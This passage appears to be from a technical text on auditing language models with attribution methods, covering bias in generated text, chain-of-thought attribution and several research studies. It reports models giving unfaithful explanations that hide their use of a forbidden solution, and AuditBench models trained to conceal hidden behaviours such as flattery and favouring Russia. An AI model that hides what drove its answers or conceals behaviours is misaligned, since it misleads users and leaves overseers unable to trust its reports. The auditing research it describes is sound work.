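The models audited so far mostly returned a label, a score or a very short answer. Even the language models that judged whether comments were toxic only had to answer yes or no. When a model writes free text, an auditor can still score each word of the prompt for its influence, but she first has to decide which part of the output to explain.

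### Choosing what to explain

Suppose a model reads a job application from Maria and writes a reply that either rejects her or invites her to an interview. It writes one token at a time, so the log probability of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a sum over tokens:

$$\ln P(y \mid x) = \sum_t \ln P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The auditor could explain one term of this sum, the whole sum, or the difference between two replies.

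A name's score depends on which output the audit explains. Suppose that for an applicant named Maria, the model's first word is "reject" with probability 0.30 and "interview" with probability 0.30. If the name is Mark instead, both probabilities are 0.20, because the model more often opens with a greeting. Explaining the log probability of "reject" alone gives the name Maria a score of ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, as if the name counted against her. The difference between the log probabilities of "reject" and "interview" is 0 for both names, which suggests that the name favours neither decision.

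Explaining the whole reply also has a problem, because copied words can inflate a prompt token's score. If the reply begins "Dear Maria", masking her name in the prompt might lower the probability of that token from 0.9 to 0.001. This would add 6.8 to the name's log-probability score, whatever the model decided. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores prompt tokens by their effect on the whole response, so auditors using it would have to watch for this kind of copying.

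*DeltaTrace* (2026) lets the user pick any span of the response. It compares the span's score under the original prompt and under a copy with the chosen tokens masked, then divides the change among those tokens into positive or negative shares that add up to the total. The method traces the change backwards through the network instead of running the model once per token, which helps with long prompts. Deleting the tokens of a 30,000-token contract one by one would take 30,000 runs, and many deletions would change nothing because contracts are repetitive.

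### When reasoning comes before the answer

Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, and attributions for the answer can then fall on this reasoning instead of on the part of the prompt whose influence the auditor is looking for. For example, a model might write a sentence that doubts an applicant's commitment or praises their experience before it decides.

| | Maria | Mark |
|---|---|---|
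| Replies that express doubts | 60% | 20% |
| Rejections after doubts | 90% | 90% |
| Rejections after praise | 10% | 10% |
| Rejections overall | 58% | 26% |

The name more than doubles the rejection rate, but it makes no further difference once the model has written its reasoning. A method that keeps the reasoning fixed and explains only the decision would therefore give the name a score of zero. *DeltaTrace* also keeps the earlier tokens of the response fixed, but the auditor can include the reasoning in the span it explains. For a reply that expresses doubts, the name would then get a score of ln(0.60/0.20) = 1.10 relative to Mark's.

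*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) estimates how much each token contributes directly to every later one in models that take images and text, then also counts the influence that passes through the reasoning. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) scores the steps of the reasoning by their effect on the log probability of later text. In tests on four reasoning models, these scores were more faithful than those of other methods. A high score on the sentence about Maria's commitment would explain the rejection, but the auditor would still have to find out what in the application led to that sentence.

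The auditor can test this more simply and directly by generating 40 complete replies for each name, including the reasoning, and counting the rejections. A gap of 32 points would usually show up in a sample of that size.

### Checking the reasons a model gives

If a model rejects Maria partly because of her name but never mentions the name in its reasoning, readers will misunderstand why it rejected her. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, use attribution to catch such omissions. They remove a feature that they had told the model to ignore, then check whether the answer changes and whether the original reasoning mentioned using the feature. This is occlusion applied to one feature chosen in advance.

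In the first experiment, Llama 3.1 8B solved algebra problems. Each prompt included a "math book" containing the solution and an instruction not to use it. In the second, the model chose a male or female pronoun for a sentence about a person with a given occupation, such as toolmaker, with an instruction not to rely on stereotypes. To remove the feature, the team replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the occupation with a neutral word such as "person".

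The model was 18.1 points more accurate when the book contained the solution, but the share of responses that mentioned using it rose by only 1.6 points. The team also counted an individual explanation as unfaithful if the answer was correct (or stereotypical) only with the feature present and the explanation didn't mention the feature. By this measure, 24.8% of the algebra explanations and 13.7% of the pronoun explanations were unfaithful. Both figures may be somewhat too high, because some answers would probably change after any edit.

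Training can make such omissions more common. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores responses in place of human judges. Its only input is the text, so its scores can't reflect whether a correct answer came from the forbidden solution. When Ferreira and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best of 16 responses, algebra accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that mentioned using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

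The remedy was to add a sentence to suspicious responses, stating that the model had used the feature, before the reward model scored them. The table shows the share of unfaithful explanations after training on that reward model's preferences.

| Training | Algebra | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| Ordinary reward model | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| Admission added if removing the feature changed the answer | 28.3% | 10.7% |
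| Admission added only if the answer was also correct or stereotypical | 23.6% | 12.3% |

The remedy worked well for pronouns but hardly at all for algebra. The check is more convincing than asking a model about its biases, but it only works if the auditor already suspects a feature and can remove it cleanly.

### Models reached only through an interface

Outside auditors often have only black-box access, without even the model's probabilities, and the same prompt can produce a different reply each time. So if an auditor changes one word and the reply changes, the new word may not be the cause.

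Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, therefore compare whole sets of replies. Their method, distribution-based sensitivity analysis, works as follows:

1. Sample a set of replies to the original prompt. The default in their code is 40.
2. Replace one word with a close substitute. They asked GPT-4 for synonyms.
3. Sample a set of replies to the altered prompt.
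4. Convert every reply into an embedding, so that replies with similar meanings are close together.
5. Measure the energy distance $E$ between the two sets.
6. Shuffle the replies, split them into two random sets and recompute $E$, 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which $E$ is at least as large as it was for the real sets.
7. Repeat this for other substitutes, average the results to get the word's score, and move on to the next word.

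The energy distance is

$$E = 2\,\bar d(Y, Y') - \bar d(Y, Y) - \bar d(Y', Y')$$

where $Y$ and $Y'$ are the two sets and $\bar d$ is the average distance between pairs of replies. If that average is 0.30 between the sets, 0.20 within the first and 0.22 within the second, then $E$ is 0.18. If the word makes no difference, replies from different sets are about as far apart as replies from the same set, and $E$ is close to zero.

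Rauba and colleagues use a contract for AI software as one example. "Agreement", "California" and "AI software" had large effects on the replies, while "product" and "governed" had small ones. They say this validates the model's behaviour. I'm not convinced, because they judged the scores only by whether they looked sensible. A lawyer might well expect the deadline or the 50% refund to matter more than the state.

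In the other example, a clinical note describes a 45-year-old man with heart failure. None of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect, and the team concludes that the model is stable. But the note states the diagnosis outright, so replacing another word with a synonym was unlikely to change the output much. Averaging p-values can also hide a real effect. If one synonym gives 0.001 and two others give 0.40 and 0.50, the average is 0.30, which is not significant.

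The choice of substitutes matters even more in a bias audit. Replacing "male" with a synonym such as "man" leaves the patient's sex unchanged, so "male" could score near zero even in a model that treats men and women very differently. The auditor should use "female" instead, since the method allows any substitution. The score also has no sign and doesn't distinguish a change of tone from a change of treatment, so the auditor has to read the replies behind a high score.

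The word rankings differed greatly between models. Of 21 pairs of models, 17 had a rank correlation of 0.25 or less, and the correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was only 0.14. Rauba and colleagues attribute this to real differences between the models. Some of the variation could be noise, which running the analysis twice on the same model would reveal. But a single run on a 50-word note already takes about 6,000 replies, with 40 replies per prompt and three substitutes per word.

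### Which words favour the stereotype

Another approach starts from pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they name. In one Filipino pair, Mr. Reyes always reprimands either his female helper or his male helper. If a model consistently finds the stereotypical sentence more probable, it has absorbed the stereotype. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025), in *Bias Attribution in Filipino Language Models*, ask which of the shared words contribute to that preference. For a shared word $u$, their bias attribution score is

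$$b(u) = \sqrt{\text{JSD}(P_{\text{more}} \,\|\, G_u)} - \sqrt{\text{JSD}(P_{\text{less}} \,\|\, G_u)}$$

$P_{\text{more}}$ is the model's distribution over the words that could replace $u$ in the more stereotypical sentence, and $P_{\text{less}}$ is the corresponding distribution for the other sentence. $G_u$ gives the correct word a probability of 1. JSD is again the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A negative score means the word fits better in the more stereotypical sentence and so pushes the model towards it, while a positive score means the opposite.

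The formula is simpler than it looks. Because $G_u$ puts all its weight on one word, each divergence depends only on the probability $p$ that the model gives to that word:

$$\text{JSD} = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,p\log_2 p - (1+p)\log_2(1+p)\,\big]$$

If the model gives "helper" a probability of 0.30 in the sentence about a woman and 0.20 in the one about a man, the score is 0.70 − 0.78 = −0.08.

Filipino words often have many parts, which models split into several tokens, so Gamboa and colleagues average the scores of each word's tokens. They applied the method to four models and 204 sentence pairs. In the sentence about Mr. Reyes, the words for "reprimand" (−0.0065), "always" (−0.0059) and "helper" (−0.0032) pushed a Filipino model towards the female version. The team suggests that the model associates subordinate roles with women. However, the largest score was +0.0078, for a grammatical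 marker, and the sentence's scores nearly cancel out.

The second example compares a gay man who sleeps around with a straight man who does the same. Gamboa and colleagues write that "fornicating" had the most negative score, −0.0315, but their table gives "and" a lower one, −0.040. The first two words of the sentence scored almost exactly zero because the model processes text from left to right, so the group word can't affect the probability of anything before it. Those scores are therefore not evidence that the two words are harmless.

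They also grouped the words by meaning and found that words for relationships, such as "friend" and "lover", pushed all four models towards the stereotype 55% to 62% of the time. These percentages are consistent with a category of only 11 to 13 words, so one or two words could change the result. The single-sentence scores are probably more useful than the category comparison as leads for further tests.

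### Hiding a tie from a captioning model

For a model that describes pictures, the cue may be an object. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an object affects a model's output by hiding it. The user names a concept, such as "tie", and a separate vision-language model finds the 50 images that match it best. It then divides each image into patches and selects those that match the concept unusually well, typically about 7%. The method hides these patches with whichever of seven fillings, such as blurring, best removes the concept, then runs the audited model on the original and altered images.

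The team measured gender bias in each caption by adding up the probabilities of male words such as "he" and subtracting those of female words such as "she". An object's attribution score is the average drop in this difference when they hide the object, divided by the standard deviation across images. A positive score means the object shifts captions toward male words.

They scored 79 objects in ten captioning models and listed the 20 most male and the 20 most female objects for each model. The male list included the tie for nine models, the toaster for eight, and the backpack and sandwich for seven each. The female list included the cake for seven models, and the hair dryer, teddy bear, carrot and umbrella for six each.

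If the rankings were random and independent, one or two of the 79 objects would reach six models on each list. Any one of the objects at six could therefore easily be a coincidence, but the results for the tie and the toaster are hard to explain by chance. The scores don't show that the captions were wrong, since most people in ties are probably men. Hiding a tie also covers part of the wearer's chest, which can itself indicate gender, so hiding an equally large patch next to the tie would be a useful control.

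The method can't hide abstract concepts such as lighting. On image classifiers, its scores agreed with a reference measure better than TCAV's did. But the reference measure also came from hiding regions, which favours this method, so Tokas and colleagues ran an extra experiment to address that.

### A caution from attention heads

Some researchers attribute bias to parts of the model instead of words. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, first look for words that lead a model to guess a person's group. Low entropy in the model's prediction marks a strong cue. If "nurturing" makes it predict a woman with 90% probability, the entropy is 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. They then use integrated gradients to find the neurons involved and hold their values constant. An auditor could stop after the first step, which produces a list of biased words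 without using attribution.

Other methods target attention heads, the units in each layer that separately compute attention weights. One collects responses under two styles of prompt, labels each response fair or unfair, and switches off the heads that score highly for unfair responses but not for fair ones. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) tested this design on two open models. The questions asked the models to choose between groups, such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. A response counted as unfair if it picked a group and fair if it declined.

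At first the scores seemed to measure response length. On one model, the ranking of heads by length had a correlation of −0.95 with the ranking by fairness. Alam then asked the same questions with four prompts, including one that called for a single short sentence. With that prompt, length explained only 1% of the variation in the scores. Across all four, which prompt was used explained 64%. The fairness label was also almost interchangeable with whether the response named a group, so the scores could have reflected either.

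Switching off the selected heads didn't reduce unfairness in any valid test. In one run, the unfair share fell by 12.7 points, but 25 of the 80 responses had become impossible to classify. Of the other 55, 32 (58%) were unfair. If Alam had counted the 25 unusable responses as fair, the unfair share would have been 40%, and a badly damaged model would have looked much fairer.

The 64% figure applies to one statistic for attention heads and does not measure how much of a token score comes from the prompt's wording. But an auditor who pools token scores from several prompt templates could make the same mistake. She should compare groups within one template, then check whether the result holds in others. Masking words can also damage the output, so she should report unusable replies separately. Swapping one name for another avoids much of this problem because the rest of the prompt stays the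 same. Alam also recommends comparing the selected heads with at least ten random sets. The equivalent for token scores would be to mask randomly chosen words.

### Models with hidden behaviours

None of these studies shows whether token scores help an auditor discover something they didn't already suspect. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 language models for such tests. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and was trained not to admit it. The auditor was also a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if one of its ten final guesses was right.

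| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

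The helper model wrote many varied prompts for the tool, which made a large difference. The team also tried other ways of reading or changing a model's internal activity, which helped with some models, but the best black-box tools did better. For the models that were hardest to audit, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

*AuditBench* tested 13 configurations, none of which scored the tokens of a prompt, so it provides no evidence for or against token attribution. One of the hidden behaviours suggests where attribution could be useful. Some models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. As with the "lighthouse" rule, attribution could highlight "Anthropic" only in a prompt that already contained the word. Asking the model to write the user's messages solved this problem, because the model invented users from Anthropic. With that tool and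 a helper model, the auditor found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools can surface the right evidence without helping the auditor. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the auditor never used the tool. The auditor also spent time on false leads from Petri's transcripts. A test of token attribution should therefore measure both whether the scores contain the evidence and whether the auditor reaches the right conclusion.

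Planted shortcuts would allow such a test, as they did for text classifiers. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) reports a related test on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, but it scored features inside the model instead of tokens. The test compared pairs of sentences with a known difference in sentiment. The scores were fairly good at locating inserted sentiment (AUC 0.79) but hardly better than guessing at locating deletions (0.52). If token scores have the same weakness, an audit based on them could miss a model that reacts to what an applicant leaves out.

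A developer could run the token version of this test by training a model to reject applications that contain an arbitrary word, letting it write its reasoning before it decides, and checking how highly each attribution method ranks that word. The developer could also use the *AuditBench* models whose behaviour depends on a phrase in the prompt, which Sheshadri and colleagues have released.

### Scoring every one-word reply

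An auditor can sometimes test a reward model on every possible input of a certain kind instead of using attribution. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", which came to about 128,000 or 256,000 replies per model. The ten included both reward models that Ferreira and colleagues used.

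One reward model gave some of its highest scores to "love" and "wonder", while another scored "freedom" highly. Insults and fragments of computer code scored near the bottom, but so did words for minority groups. In one model, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score. Christian and colleagues think the words for minority groups score low because they appear disproportionately in the unsafe responses that reward models learn to reject. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, so a fair comparison would pair each minority group's name with an equally common name for a majority group.

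The search needs no list of suspected words, which is its main advantage over swapping names. But it covers only one-word replies to one question, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens already allows more than 16 billion two-token replies.
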